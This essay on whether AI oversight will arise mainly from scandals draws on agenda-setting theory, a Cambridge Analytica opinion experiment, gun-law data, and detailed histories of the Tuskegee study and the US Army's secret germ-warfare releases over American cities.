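# Whether AI oversight will be built mainly in reaction to scandals

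## What it means to build oversight in reaction to scandal

Oversight of a risky activity consists of the laws, regulators and review committees that decide who may carry it out and on what terms. In the United States, much of the oversight of risky research became law after the public learned of an abuse. The standard example is the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after the study was exposed. One might predict from this history that governments will do little serious oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) until something has gone wrong in public.

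The forecast assumes that someone does wrong, a journalist or an insider exposes it, the public gets angry, and legislators respond by passing a law. But some abuses are never exposed, some get only a day's coverage, and some get months of coverage without leading to a law. Legislators also pass some laws that no abuse prompted. Political scientists have studied how scandals lead to laws for forty years, and they know a fair amount about the early steps but rather less about the last one, the passing of a law.

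### Scandals, focusing events and windows

A scandal is a breach of a law or shared norm that becomes public and draws intense, disapproving coverage. This definition follows *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026). Every part is required, so a breach that insiders keep quiet is not yet a scandal, and neither is one that a newspaper reports on an inside page and no other outlet picks up. Whether the coverage comes depends partly on luck. Political scandals, for instance, break out more easily when the politician is already unpopular, and a crowded news week can prevent one.

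A focusing event is a sudden, striking event, such as a scandal or a hurricane, that puts a problem on the political agenda. The term comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who used it loosely in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* to cover crises, disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' own experiences. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, defined it more narrowly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates his definition, under which the event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests worse harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will change the agenda.

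His last condition fits a hurricane better than a scandal. In a scandal, somebody in charge has often known about the problem for years, and this is frequently what makes people angry. Culpepper and colleagues drop the condition because the 2008 financial crisis focused attention on banks even though Goldman Sachs knew that the market was failing well before the public did. Their broader definition seems to fit the history of research oversight better, because insiders' prior knowledge is so important there.

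Reactive oversight means rules adopted or shaped because of a harm or breach that has already become public. Anticipatory oversight means rules that a government adopts to deal with a harm before a public case of it has occurred. A policy window is the limited time after a focusing event in which a law can pass that could not pass before. A scandal may affect only a rule's adoption or only its content. It may supply the votes for a bill written years earlier with another danger in mind, or it may lead a legislature that was going to act anyway to rewrite its bill to address the scandal.

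### How attention turns into law

Kingdon built his account from interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three mostly independent "streams". The problem stream holds the troubles that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists inside and outside government develop whether or not officials are interested. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what officials take the national mood to be. A new law becomes possible when the three meet, and usually somebody has to bring them together. Kingdon called the advocates who do this policy entrepreneurs. They attach the solution they already favour to a problem that has suddenly drawn attention.

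In Kingdon's scheme, the solution has to exist before the problem gets attention, because attention moves on quickly and a workable bill that enough people can accept takes much longer to write. An advocate who misses the window has to wait for another one. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues therefore say that to succeed, an entrepreneur must, among other things, have the solution ready before drawing attention to the problem.

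For example, Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Television showed oiled animals in what viewers thought of as untouched wilderness. Environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often than they had before the spill, and they cited particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often and talked about oil spills in general. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes this kind of politics as a contest over timing. Supporters of change hurry because they know the opportunity will pass, while opponents try to delay until people start to consider what the remedy would cost.

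Most events have much less effect than the *Exxon Valdez* spill did. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open as experience of a problem builds up. Similarly, every mention of an aviation accident in Kingdon's interviews came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago within months of each other. The theory fits slow harms badly. COVID-19 filled the agenda of Congress and the press, but DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. An AI harm that accumulated over years, without a sudden event, would also fit badly. DeLeo and colleagues also warn against treating a new law as proof that anyone has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes.

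The framework is useful for analyzing past cases but much less useful for predicting which future AI incident, if any, will open a window. Birkland admits that his own theory is "retrodictive", meaning that researchers can say how focal an event was only after seeing its effects. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge a broader complaint that the many scholars who use Kingdon's vocabulary do not all mean the same things by it.

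### Two attempts to measure the mechanism

Culpepper and colleagues tested whether coverage of a scandal increases public demand for regulation. In March 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked representative samples in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about regulating technology companies. Ten days later it invited the same people back to read one of two articles, assigned at random. One described the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users through an app. The other was a neutral piece about a retailer (Office Depot, for the Americans). Both rounds were completed by 3,986 people. The researchers averaged the answers to four questions into a score from 1 to 5. One of the questions asked whether to regulate more even if that meant fewer inventions like the iPhone.

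Compared with the neutral article, the scandal article raised support for regulation modestly in all four countries, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and by 0.10 in the United Kingdom. The personal importance people attached to the issue rose more, by 0.44 points across the whole sample. Anger rose by 1.58 points, and in the researchers' statistical model it accounts for almost all of the change in opinion. Readers who were initially calm about technology companies moved more than those who were already angry (0.32 against 0.13), which is evidence against the idea that scandals only affect people who were already angry.

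The left and the right reacted about equally. Culpepper and colleagues had expected this because a company, unlike a politician, usually has no party to defend it. They make an exception for companies with politically active chief executives, which may matter for AI because technology executives have become so prominent in American politics.

Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share with strong support for regulation (a score above 4) rose from 36% to 50%. Among progressives who read it, the share rose from 53% to 63%. These are the paper's most quotable figures, but they need more care because they only compare the article's readers before and after, and the main text gives no matching percentages for the control group. Some of the rise could come from answering the same questions twice, or from other news that fortnight. A small shift in the average can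 also move many people past a cut-off if they started near it. The 0.32 and the 0.10 are more reliable because they are based on a comparison with the control group.

The experiment has other limits. It used one scandal, by then five years old, and the article told readers that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which alone could have annoyed them. It measured only opinions and stated intentions. Readers' willingness to sign a petition or contact a representative rose clearly in Germany and the United States but not in France or the United Kingdom. Culpepper and colleagues point out that the European Union and California have passed strict technology laws since Cambridge Analytica, but the experiment cannot show that the scandal led to those laws.

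*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019), published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020, examines how events lead to laws in a very different field. The economists collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 enacted gun laws from all fifty American states between 1990 and 2014. A mass shooting is more a focusing event than a scandal, but its timing is close to random, so they could compare a state's lawmaking before and after a shooting with lawmaking in other states over the same years.

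A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state, even though mass shootings caused only around 0.13% of American gun deaths. One death in a mass shooting led to roughly as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides.

Where Republicans controlled the legislature, however, the number of enacted laws that *loosened* gun restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on enacted laws under Democratic legislatures, and none overall on laws that tightened restrictions. The result for tightening laws is weaker than it sounds, because only 37% of the laws could be included in this part of the analysis. Hired readers had judged from short summaries whether each law tightened or loosened the rules, and they disagreed too often to classify the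 rest. Shootings with ten or more deaths did lead to more tightening laws, but that finding rests on eleven cases. The method also misses any response at the national level.

Even so, the pattern doesn't fit the simple story well, because the shock brought more legislation but the party in power decided which way the laws went. Expecting a frightening AI incident to produce strict AI rules therefore also means assuming something about who will be in office and what they already want. Guns may be an extreme case, because American parties settled their positions on them long ago. Culpepper and colleagues describe technology regulation as an issue on which many voters have not made up their minds, so an AI scandal might move opinion in one direction more easily, though less so if the parties took sides.

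### After a scandal, or because of one

A scandal can fully account for a law that follows it, affect only when the law passes, or have no effect on it. Birkland's examples show how easy it is to misjudge the scandal's role.

The American nuclear industry was already well into decline when a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, though many people believe that the accident finished the industry off. The closed circle of officials and congressmen that had promoted nuclear power had broken up five years earlier, and regulators had become more sceptical before the accident. Birkland quotes the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who judged that by 1974 the civilian nuclear option was "for all practical purposes, dead".

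The USA Patriot Act of 2001 is a different case. Congress passed it within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and it is hard to imagine it passing that autumn without them. But politicians who favoured tougher criminal law and wider surveillance powers had wanted many of its provisions for years. So the attacks explain when the law passed, but much less of what was in it. Congress also acted before anyone had worked out what had gone wrong. The commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year after them and reported in 2004.

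A scandal and the law that follows it may also both result from a change in attitudes, which is harder to spot. A practice can go on for decades without shocking anyone and then become shocking because attitudes have changed, and the same change might have produced new rules without the scandal. If places without a scandal adopt much the same rule at about the same time, the scandal probably didn't cause the rule. The sociologist Adam Hedgecoe has taken a similar approach to testing the scandal explanation against British hospital research. Evidence within a single country can also help show whether the scandal mattered, such as a stalled bill that suddenly moved, opponents who switched their votes, or clauses that appeared in the text only after the news broke.

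The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember Tuskegee partly because it led to a law. They forget scandals that led to no law, and laws that a ministry drafted and passed without controversy, so a list of scandals followed by laws will always make the connection look stronger than it is.

### Five questions to ask of each case

Five questions help to separate these possibilities in a particular history.

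1. What was known before? If officials already had the facts, the exposure changed who was paying attention and left the evidence much as it was. It also means that ignorance does not explain the earlier lack of rules.

2. What made it public? A leak, a reporter, a lawsuit and a company's own disclosure are different routes, and some are much less dependable than others. Oversight that waits for scandals depends on one of them working.

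3. Was a rule already drafted? If so, the scandal mostly supplied the timing, and the content goes back to whoever wrote the draft and to what worried them then. Advocates know this. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control groups would in future be ready to promote specific policies whenever the issue made news.

4. What did the rule cover and omit? After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for prevention. Congress settled on harsher penalties and funds for school security and prevention programmes, which were things that it had the power to enact. A rule can miss a cause that everyone was discussing because the legislature had no easy means of reaching it.

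5. How long did it last unchanged? Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) sets out Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a "policy monopoly", an arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. While one holds, policy can stand still for a long time. A rule written in a hurry may get its corrections in the next session of the legislature, or it may create the very committees and experts who go on to define the problem for decades.

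## Tuskegee and the National Research Act of 1974

*Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* credits the National Research Act to the public outcry over Tuskegee and to doctors' alarm about earlier cases. This is roughly right about the Act, but Tuskegee can't explain the core of American research oversight, which is the requirement that a committee approve a study on people before it starts. The Public Health Service had already made that approval a condition of its research grants in 1966, and by 1973 more than 700 institutions had such committees.

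### Forty years in Macon County

Around 1930 the US Public Health Service surveyed syphilis in six southern counties with money from the Julius Rosenwald Fund, a charity. Macon County, Alabama, which includes the town of Tuskegee, had the highest rate. The survey found that mass treatment of poor rural Black people was feasible, but after the economy collapsed nobody acted on the finding. In 1932 Taliaferro Clark, who had written the survey's report, proposed to observe the untreated patients instead. He called it a "ready-made situation". In *Racism and Research*, the historian Brandt (1978) reconstructed what happened next from the Service's letters in the National Archives.

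Clark planned a six-month study in which doctors would examine Black men with latent syphilis, the stage after the early symptoms fade, but would not treat them. Everyone involved assumed that such men would never seek treatment. But Raymond Vonderlehr, the doctor who went to recruit them, found that the men came because he offered treatment, and they kept coming back for it. So he handed out mercury ointment, which did nothing, and gave some younger men doses of an arsenic drug too small to work. The doctors told the men that they had "bad blood", a local name for syphilis and several other complaints. The letter inviting them to a spinal tap, a painful and purely diagnostic procedure, called it a last chance for "special free treatment".

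Doctors knew that untreated syphilis was dangerous. In a 1933 textbook, Joseph Moore, a leading specialist, put the chance of progression, relapse or death in latent cases at 25 to 30% without treatment and about 5% with the toxic arsenic and bismuth drugs then in use. Moore nevertheless advised the Tuskegee study, on the theory that syphilis in Black patients was "almost a different disease".

In 1933 the Service decided to follow the men until they died so that autopsies could confirm what the disease had done to them. From 1935 a foundation, the Milbank Memorial Fund, paid about $50 towards each man's burial, which helped win the families' cooperation. The study eventually had 399 men with syphilis and 201 without it, according to *Report on Charge I* (1973) by a later government inquiry, the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel. The panel could find no written research plan.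 When men in the comparison group caught syphilis, the researchers moved them into the other group.

The Service also kept other people from treating the men. In 1934 Vonderlehr asked local Black doctors not to treat them. In the early 1940s the Service gave the same warning to the state health department, which was sending a mobile clinic to Tuskegee. When the army drafted some of the men in 1941 and told them to start treatment at once, the Service asked the draft board to exclude 256 men from treatment, and the board agreed. Penicillin was in general use by 1953 at the latest, but the Service never offered it. Even so, almost 30% of the men had received some penicillin by 1952, though only 7.5% had received an adequate dose. Vonderlehr wrote to a colleague that he hoped antibiotics had not "interfered too much with this project".

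Brandt says at least 28 deaths, and perhaps more than 100, were directly due to syphilis. The higher figure seems to come from applying a 1955 estimate, that about 30% of the untreated men would die of the disease, to the whole group.

### What doctors and officials already knew

None of this was secret within medicine. The researchers presented their first paper at the American Medical Association's annual meeting in 1936 and published new results every four to six years into the 1960s. A 1946 paper reported that the syphilitic men had died at nearly twice the rate of the comparison group. Brandt found no significant protest from the medical profession during the study's forty years.

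Peter Buxtun, who tracked venereal disease cases for the Service in San Francisco, did protest. In 1966 he overheard colleagues discussing the study and requested documents from the Communicable Disease Center (now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC), the part of the Service that by then ran the study. The center sent him ten reports. Breed (2022), in *Tuskegee syphilis exposé at 50*, writes that Buxtun twice told his superiors that the study was unethical, and that they in effect told him to mind his own work.

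Officials at the center had discussed the racial side of the study in 1965, and the minutes record that it "will not affect the study". In February 1969 they convened outside experts, who met for three hours and ten minutes to decide whether to go on. One of the five committee members came from the Milbank Memorial Fund, which had paid for the burials. Another, J. Lawton Smith, told the group: "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it." Jay Katz, a psychiatrist at Yale Law School who sat on the later inquiry, read a longer transcript. In *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*, Katz describes one member repeatedly arguing that they had a moral duty to treat the men. The others worried about criticism but took comfort in the thought that good relations with the local medical society would spare them from answering it, and the committee let the study continue.

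Two of the center's doctors, Anne Yobs and Arnold Schroeter, wrote memos in 1970 on how to end the study. That September James Lucas, the assistant chief of the venereal disease branch, conceded in a memo that the study would not help to prevent or cure a single case of infectious syphilis, but he still recommended continuing it. By then the people in charge knew almost every fact that would shock the country two years later, and some of them no longer believed in the study's scientific value.

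### How the story got out

The story took a long route to publication and could have failed at several points. Buxtun's friend Edith Lederer was a young Associated Press reporter in San Francisco who doubted that her editors would send her to Alabama. In the summer of 1972 she gave his documents to a colleague, Jean Heller, who was working at the Democratic convention in Miami Beach. The Service refused to talk to Heller. Then one of her sources remembered seeing something about the study in a small medical publication, and librarians in Washington found a journal that had been reporting its results every couple of years without raising alarm among doctors. The journal gave Heller proof of the study, and the Service gave in when faced with it.

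The story ran on 25 July 1972, six years after Buxtun had first heard of the study. The text, reprinted in the Associated Press's *50th anniversary* (2022), understates how many infected men went untreated. Officials told Heller that half of them had received the best treatment then known, which would have left about 200 untreated, but the study had put all 399 in its untreated group. Still, the officials hardly defended the project. J. D. Millar, who ran what remained of it, said it had posed a "definite serious moral problem" from the beginning.

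The reaction outside medicine was intense. Katz complained that medical associations and journals mostly ignored the affair, apart from a long editorial in the *Southern Medical Journal* that exonerated the study and criticized the "irresponsible press".

### The review committees that already existed

The system that Congress made law in 1974 had begun two decades earlier at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of the Public Health Service. When the NIH opened its research hospital, the Clinical Center, in July 1953, the hospital's medical board adopted a procedure called group consideration. Before a risky study began, a committee not involved in it had to judge whether the investigator had planned to protect the participants. Patients also had to consent in writing, according to the historian Schrag's *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (2009).

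The rule applied only inside that hospital, while most of the NIH's money went to researchers elsewhere. In 1963 one of them, a respected cancer specialist, injected cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. He was sure the injections were harmless and thought the word "cancer" would upset people needlessly, so he didn't explain the experiment or ask for consent. New York newspapers reported it in 1964. Early that year the NIH set up an internal group to study the ethics of clinical research, and the group took the Clinical Center's procedure as its model. In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, announced that the Public Health Service would fund outside research on people only if a committee at the researcher's institution had reviewed it.

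That June, four months after the order, Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesia, published a famous article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing 22 ethically doubtful studies. They included the cancer injections and a project in which a researcher fed hepatitis virus to children at a school for the mentally disabled. The article came too late to have prompted the order, but it made it much harder to dismiss the Brooklyn case as one man's lapse.

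The sociologist Laura Stark (2011), in *Behind Closed Doors*, argues instead that the NIH spread the committees across the country largely to steer lawsuits away from itself and towards the institutions where the research took place. She told Rubenstein (2012), in *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*, that her research began with a contradiction. Training manuals traced American research ethics to the Nuremberg Code, the principles that a military tribunal laid down after trying Nazi doctors, but historians were explaining why the Code had so little effect on American medicine. She went to the NIH's records to find out where the committees had come from.

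The NIH's grant programme grew from $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million ten years later. This created a growing legal problem, because the government was paying thousands of researchers whom it did not supervise and might be liable for their mistakes. Stewart's predecessor, Luther Terry, had maintained that scientists good enough to win a grant could be trusted to behave. The agency's lawyers disagreed. "Too much has and can happen", one of them wrote in 1965, in a document quoted in an earlier essay by Stark. Stewart sided with the lawyers, and wrote to universities that they would decide for themselves what counted as informed consent and as a subject's rights. Stark thinks this vagueness was deliberate, since a central body with detailed standards would have made the NIH responsible again. She doesn't think the lawyers were merely cynical, because they also held that people had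 a right to refuse to take part for bad reasons or for none, which was a rebuke to doctors who thought they knew best.

Stark's documents are good evidence of what the lawyers wanted but weaker evidence that scandal played no part. The lawyer who wrote that too much had already happened was writing a year after the Brooklyn story, and an agency starts to worry about lawsuits when it can picture one. The 1966 policy therefore looks partly reactive, though the scandal behind it was much smaller than Tuskegee and Congress did not need to pass a law. The policy also fits John Kingdon's point that the solution has to exist before the problem gets attention, since the NIH had already been using its solution in one hospital for more than ten years.

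The policy then expanded quickly. In December 1966 the Service said that the policy also covered behavioural and social research. In 1967 it extended committee review to studies by its own staff, and in 1971 its parent, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, applied the requirement to all the outside research it funded.

These rules should have covered Tuskegee, since the Service's own staff ran the study, but Katz points out that nobody reviewed it when Stewart issued his guidelines in 1966. Requiring review before a study starts was of little use for one that had started in 1932, and the policy for staff research left it to the investigators to report any new problems. A committee of experts finally considered the study at the 1969 meeting and approved it, which is evidence against the view that a lack of review explains Tuskegee.

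### From the story to the Act

Within weeks, in August 1972, department officials began to circulate memos arguing that the department should publish formal regulations if it did not want Congress to impose some. Schrag found that they regarded the 1971 policy, issued as a pamphlet known as the Yellow Book, as all that anyone needed, but they realised that a pamphlet would no longer satisfy Congress or the public.

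On 28 August the department appointed an advisory panel of nine people, five of them Black, to judge the study and the department's current rules. The same year, Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to turn most of the department's existing requirements into law, and Senator Hubert Humphrey, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced one to create an independent board with the power to stop experiments. The department ended the study in November, nearly four months after Heller's story.

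Senate hearings followed in February and March 1973, and senators clearly used Tuskegee as an occasion to take up other fears about medicine. They heard about government-funded sterilisations, new drugs and devices, and behaviour-modification experiments in prisons and mental hospitals. Javits was also worried about brain surgery to change behaviour, organ transplants and genetic manipulation.

The panel completed its findings on the study that April. It judged the study "ethically unjustified" even in 1932, because there was no evidence that the men had given informed consent, and said that they should have received penicillin by 1953. Brandt thinks that the panel badly misunderstood what it was investigating. It had not consulted crucial papers in the National Archives, and its remark that "submitting voluntarily is not informed consent" implied that the men had volunteered for an experiment,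 when they had come for the medical care that government doctors falsely promised them. The emphasis on penicillin suggested that the main wrong began around 1950, although the study's design had depended on withholding treatment from the start.

Brandt's criticism is fair to the majority report but less fair to Katz, who wrote in a separate statement that the men had been "exploited, manipulated, and deceived". The difference matters for what came next because better consent procedures are the natural remedy if the problem was that nobody obtained proper consent, but a much less obvious one for a government agency that lies to its patients for decades and asks other doctors to help.

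The department published draft regulations on 9 October 1973, based mainly on the committee requirement it had already imposed in 1971. It received about 200 comments, some asking it to treat medical and behavioural research differently, but had little time to deal with them. Charles McCarthy, then a new member of the NIH staff, had warned that Congress might create a separate agency to control human experimentation unless the department produced something impressive. Senator Edward Kennedy kept up the pressure, and the department skipped or cut short its normal internal checks. McCarthy later called the result "a set of flawed regulations". Another official, Richard Tropp, recalled a general understanding that the department would renegotiate the text afterwards to suit all types of research, but it never did so once the urgency had gone.

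The final regulations came out on 30 May 1974. Congress passed the *National Research Act* (1974) a few weeks later, and it became law on 12 July. Its opening lines put a programme of awards for training researchers first and the protection of research subjects second. The Act required institutions that received the department's grants to have review boards, and it authorised the department to regulate them, which the department had just done.

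### The regulator that Congress did not create

The panel had asked for much more. In *Report on Charge III*, the panel's assessment of the department's policies, Katz, Brown and two other members insisted that Tuskegee was "not an isolated phenomenon". They called committee review an important advance and wanted to keep it, but they found the committees overworked and the standards hopelessly vague. As an example, they imagined a committee applying the rules then in force to the Tuskegee study. The committee would have to weigh the risks to the men against the importance of the knowledge, with no guidance on whether knowledge alone could ever justify serious harm. The committees also worked in isolation and published nothing, so each had to answer the same questions on its own.

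Katz and colleagues proposed a permanent National Human Investigation Board, to which Congress would give authority over all federally supported research on people, including research for the Department of Defense. The board would write detailed rules, hear appeals from researchers, and publish important decisions so that precedent could build up as it does in common law. It would also set up no-fault insurance to compensate injured subjects. Each institution would have a separate group to advise subjects deciding whether to take part. Above all, the board would be independent of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, because Katz and colleagues did not believe that an agency that conducted and funded so much research could regulate it dispassionately.

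Congress created a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research with an initial term of two years. Congress extended the term twice, and the Commission finished in September 1978. One of its tasks, according to *The Protection of Human Subjects*, a guide from the federal Office of Research Integrity, was to identify the basic ethical principles for research on people, which it did in the Belmont Report. The Commission could study and recommend, but it could not license a study, stop one or punish anybody. The power to make rules stayed with the department whose doctors had run the Tuskegee study. The department's regulations covered only research it funded, so they did not apply to military research such as the germ-warfare tests that the army disclosed in 1977.

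Schrag concludes that the regulations of May 1974 "succeeded in their main mission", which was to persuade Congress to leave the department in charge. The memos and McCarthy's recollections support his account of the motive. It is harder to say whether the regulations changed votes, since an independent regulator would have had a difficult time in Congress anyway. But the department hurried out its rules while a new agency was still a threat, and the threat then faded, a sequence that is hard to explain otherwise.

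### What the scandal changed

The NIH had devised the review committee by 1953, before Tuskegee became a scandal, and began extending its use in 1966 under pressure from lawyers and a smaller scandal. In 1974 the department mostly wrote down what it was already doing. The committees would very probably have continued to multiply without Heller's story.

The scandal did give them legal force. Officials who were content with a pamphlet in July 1972 were arguing for formal regulations in August, and in their memos they gave fear of Congress as the reason. Evidence like this, from within a single country, can show whether a scandal caused a law or merely preceded it. The 1974 rules also settled matters that Stewart had left to local judgment, such as how many people sit on a board and who may serve. The National Commission was also partly a result of the scandal, but the senators who wanted it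 were concerned about brain surgery and prison experiments as well.

Other abuses had reached the newspapers without leading to a federal statute. Katz and colleagues list the cancer injections, the hepatitis experiments, drug trials in prisons and the irradiation of cancer patients in Cincinnati. Tuskegee may have led to a statute because it was worse. It lasted forty years, the government itself was responsible, and the victims were poor Black men. It may also have led to a statute because it came last, after a decade of such stories, which would fit the finding of DeLeo and colleagues that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up. Both explanations are plausible, and one case can't show how much each mattered.

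The Associated Press story had its clearest effect on the study itself. Officials had nearly all the relevant facts when they considered stopping the study in 1969 and again in 1970, but they decided to keep collecting data until the men died. Seventy-four of the men who had entered the study with syphilis were still alive when the story was published.

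## The army's open-air germ-warfare tests

The 1974 regulations did not cover the US Army. Between 1949 and 1969, the Army released bacteria and fluorescent particles over American cities to learn how a biological attack would spread, without telling the people who breathed them in. Publicity had stopped the Tuskegee study, but it can't have stopped these tests, because the public heard almost nothing about them until 1976, seven years after they ended. Congress passed laws on this kind of testing in 1969, 1977 and 1997, and only the 1977 law clearly followed from news about the releases over cities.

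### Twenty years of releases

In October 1948 Ira Baldwin, the wartime scientific director of the army's biological weapons laboratory at Camp Detrick in Maryland, reported that the country was "particularly vulnerable" to enemy agents who might spread germs in its cities. The army tested that idea in secret trials with organisms thought to be harmless. According to PBS's *Secret Testing in the United States*, it set up a special division at Detrick to run the trials, which began at the Pentagon in August 1949. Later trial sites included San Francisco, St. Louis, Minneapolis, Washington's National Airport and the New York subway. The army called the materials simulants, because they stood in for real weapons. Most were live bacteria, but some tests used zinc cadmium sulfide, a fluorescent powder that researchers could trace.

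Counts of the tests differ, probably because they cover different things. In 1977 the army put the number at 239. The historical appendix to the National Research Council's *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests* (1997) gives 160 tests with simulants at 66 places in the United States and Canada. *Human Experimentation* (Conahan 1994), testimony to Congress from its audit office, puts the number of tests on unaware populations at several hundred.

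The army always described the programme as defensive, which was only partly true. The National Research Council says the zinc cadmium sulfide tests were also used to estimate what an American attack on Soviet cities would require, and that researchers chose St. Louis and Minneapolis partly because they resembled those cities in climate and terrain. To hide this purpose, the researchers told local officials they were studying smoke screens.

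### Eleven patients in San Francisco

In September 1950 a navy ship off San Francisco released *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium the army favoured because its red colour made it easy to trace. The results indicated that the cloud reached nearly all of the city's 800,000 residents.

Edward Nevin, a 75-year-old retired pipe fitter, was in hospital recovering from prostate surgery at the time. Priceonomics, an online magazine, reports that he developed a urinary infection on 29 September, two days after the tests. Doctors found *Serratia* in his urine. The infection spread to his heart and killed him. The hospital, which belonged to Stanford University, had never recorded the bacterium in a patient before, but it had eleven cases by the following February. The other ten patients survived. The doctors thought the outbreak so unusual that they described it in a medical journal in 1951, though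 they had not found the source.

The army heard about the outbreak. Balcom, in *This is (Not) a Test*, a student history that is sometimes careless with details, describes a secret military panel that looked into it. The panel decided that the infections had come from the hospital and that the timing was "coincidental". It said that tests with the same bacterium could continue, over populated areas if necessary. A letter from the family's lawyer, Nevin (1981), confirms that a committee had reviewed the death, since he asked to question one of its members under oath.

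The army's release may have caused Nevin's death, but the evidence does not establish that it did. The timing fits, the infection was very rare, and all eleven samples responded to drugs in the same way, which suggests a common source. That source could also have been contamination in the hospital. Eleven cases over almost five months in one hospital look more like an infection passing around a ward than like the direct effect of a cloud that had covered the whole city. George Connell of the Center for Disease Control told senators in 1977 that doctors generally found *Serratia* infections in patients who had had catheters, and Nevin's infection, which began in the urinary tract after prostate surgery, fits that pattern. Both explanations could be true, since the army's bacteria could have got into the hospital and then spread there. Nobody has shown that the strain in the patients was the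 one released from the ship.

The evidence from other places is weaker. In Calhoun County, Alabama, where the army released two kinds of bacteria in 1952, reported pneumonia cases rose from 98 in 1951 to 333 in 1952, then fell to 139 the year after. But Alabama also had an influenza epidemic early in 1952, so the bacteria may not have caused the increase. Cawthon's local newspaper story, *2 bacteria reported used in 1952 testing*, quotes a state health official who said that nobody could be certain of the cause. The army could offer little reassurance because it had never monitored the health of the people it exposed.

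The best study of harm is the National Research Council's 1997 review of the fluorescent powder, zinc cadmium sulfide, which found no evidence that it could have made people sick at the levels used in the tests. Balcom counters this finding with a warning from Leonard Cole, a political scientist who wrote a book about the tests, that it would have been prudent to err on the side of caution. But Cole said this at a congressional hearing in 1994, before the finding came out. His point still stands, because the army could not have relied in 1953 on a safety review from 1997. The Council's conclusion covers only the powder, so it has no bearing on Nevin's case.

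### The army's defence and the family's lawsuit

In 1977 the army maintained that the tests were not human experimentation because it had been studying how particles move through a city, and the people there were "unwitting bystanders, not targets". On this view the tests had no subjects, so the army did not need anyone's informed consent.

This position is plausible for some of the tests, since researchers who sample the air in a street are studying the air, and the army made no attempt to find out whether anyone fell ill. (Whether such bystanders count as "human subjects" under federal regulations is a separate legal question.) But it doesn't fit a 1951 test in which the navy contaminated a shipment to a supply base in Norfolk, Virginia, partly with a fungus. According to a report made public in 1980, planners chose the fungus to simulate a disease to which they believed Black workers were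 especially susceptible, because the base employed many of them. The workers' presence therefore mattered to the test's design. Balcom argues more broadly that the city tests depended on people going about their day as usual, and so on their not knowing about the tests. That seems right for the subway, though less so for tests of how a cloud drifts over rooftops. Stephen Weitzman, a microbiologist who testified in 1977, asked why a deserted mine shaft wouldn't have done as well as the subway.

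Sixty-seven of Nevin's descendants sued the government in 1977 for $11 million. The lawyer in the family later said they had wanted the facts more than the money, and the case did bring classified documents into the open. The trial court ruled for the government. PBS says the family lost mainly because it could not prove that the two strains were the same.

The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal, *Mabel Nevin v. United States* (1983), on whether the government could be sued over the choice of bacterium. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence but exempts "discretionary" decisions, which the court took to mean decisions made at the planning level. The family argued that the exemption did not cover this choice, but the judges disagreed. General Anthony McAuliffe, the army's Chief Chemical Officer, had personally approved the bacterium after he and another officer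 had each looked into its safety. He had to weigh national security, secrecy and medical risk, and the judges did not think a court was equipped to weigh them again. They vacated the trial court's judgment and ordered it to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, so no ruling on what killed Nevin stands.

Under the decision, a general who approves a dangerous test after considering the politics is, oddly, better protected from a lawsuit than a technician who carries it out badly. The lawsuit helped make information public but could do little to deter the next test, and any limits would have to come from Congress or the President.

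### Dead sheep and the law of 1969

By then Congress had already passed one law on open-air testing, though it knew little about the releases over cities. In 1968 more than 6,000 sheep died in Utah near Dugway Proving Ground, where the army tested chemical weapons. In a speech in the 1969 Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie called the deaths the first major incident in a run of bad news about the testing and disposal of such weapons. He said members of Congress had been only "vaguely aware" of the research until a year earlier.

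On 19 November 1969 Congress restricted the transport, open-air testing and disposal of chemical and biological warfare agents. Before any open-air test, the Secretary of Defense had to determine that it was necessary for national security and give the details to the health secretary, who could have the Surgeon General review the dangers. The section's heading in the US Code also lists a presidential determination and notice to Congress and state governors. The Defense Department also had to report its spending on research on these agents every year.

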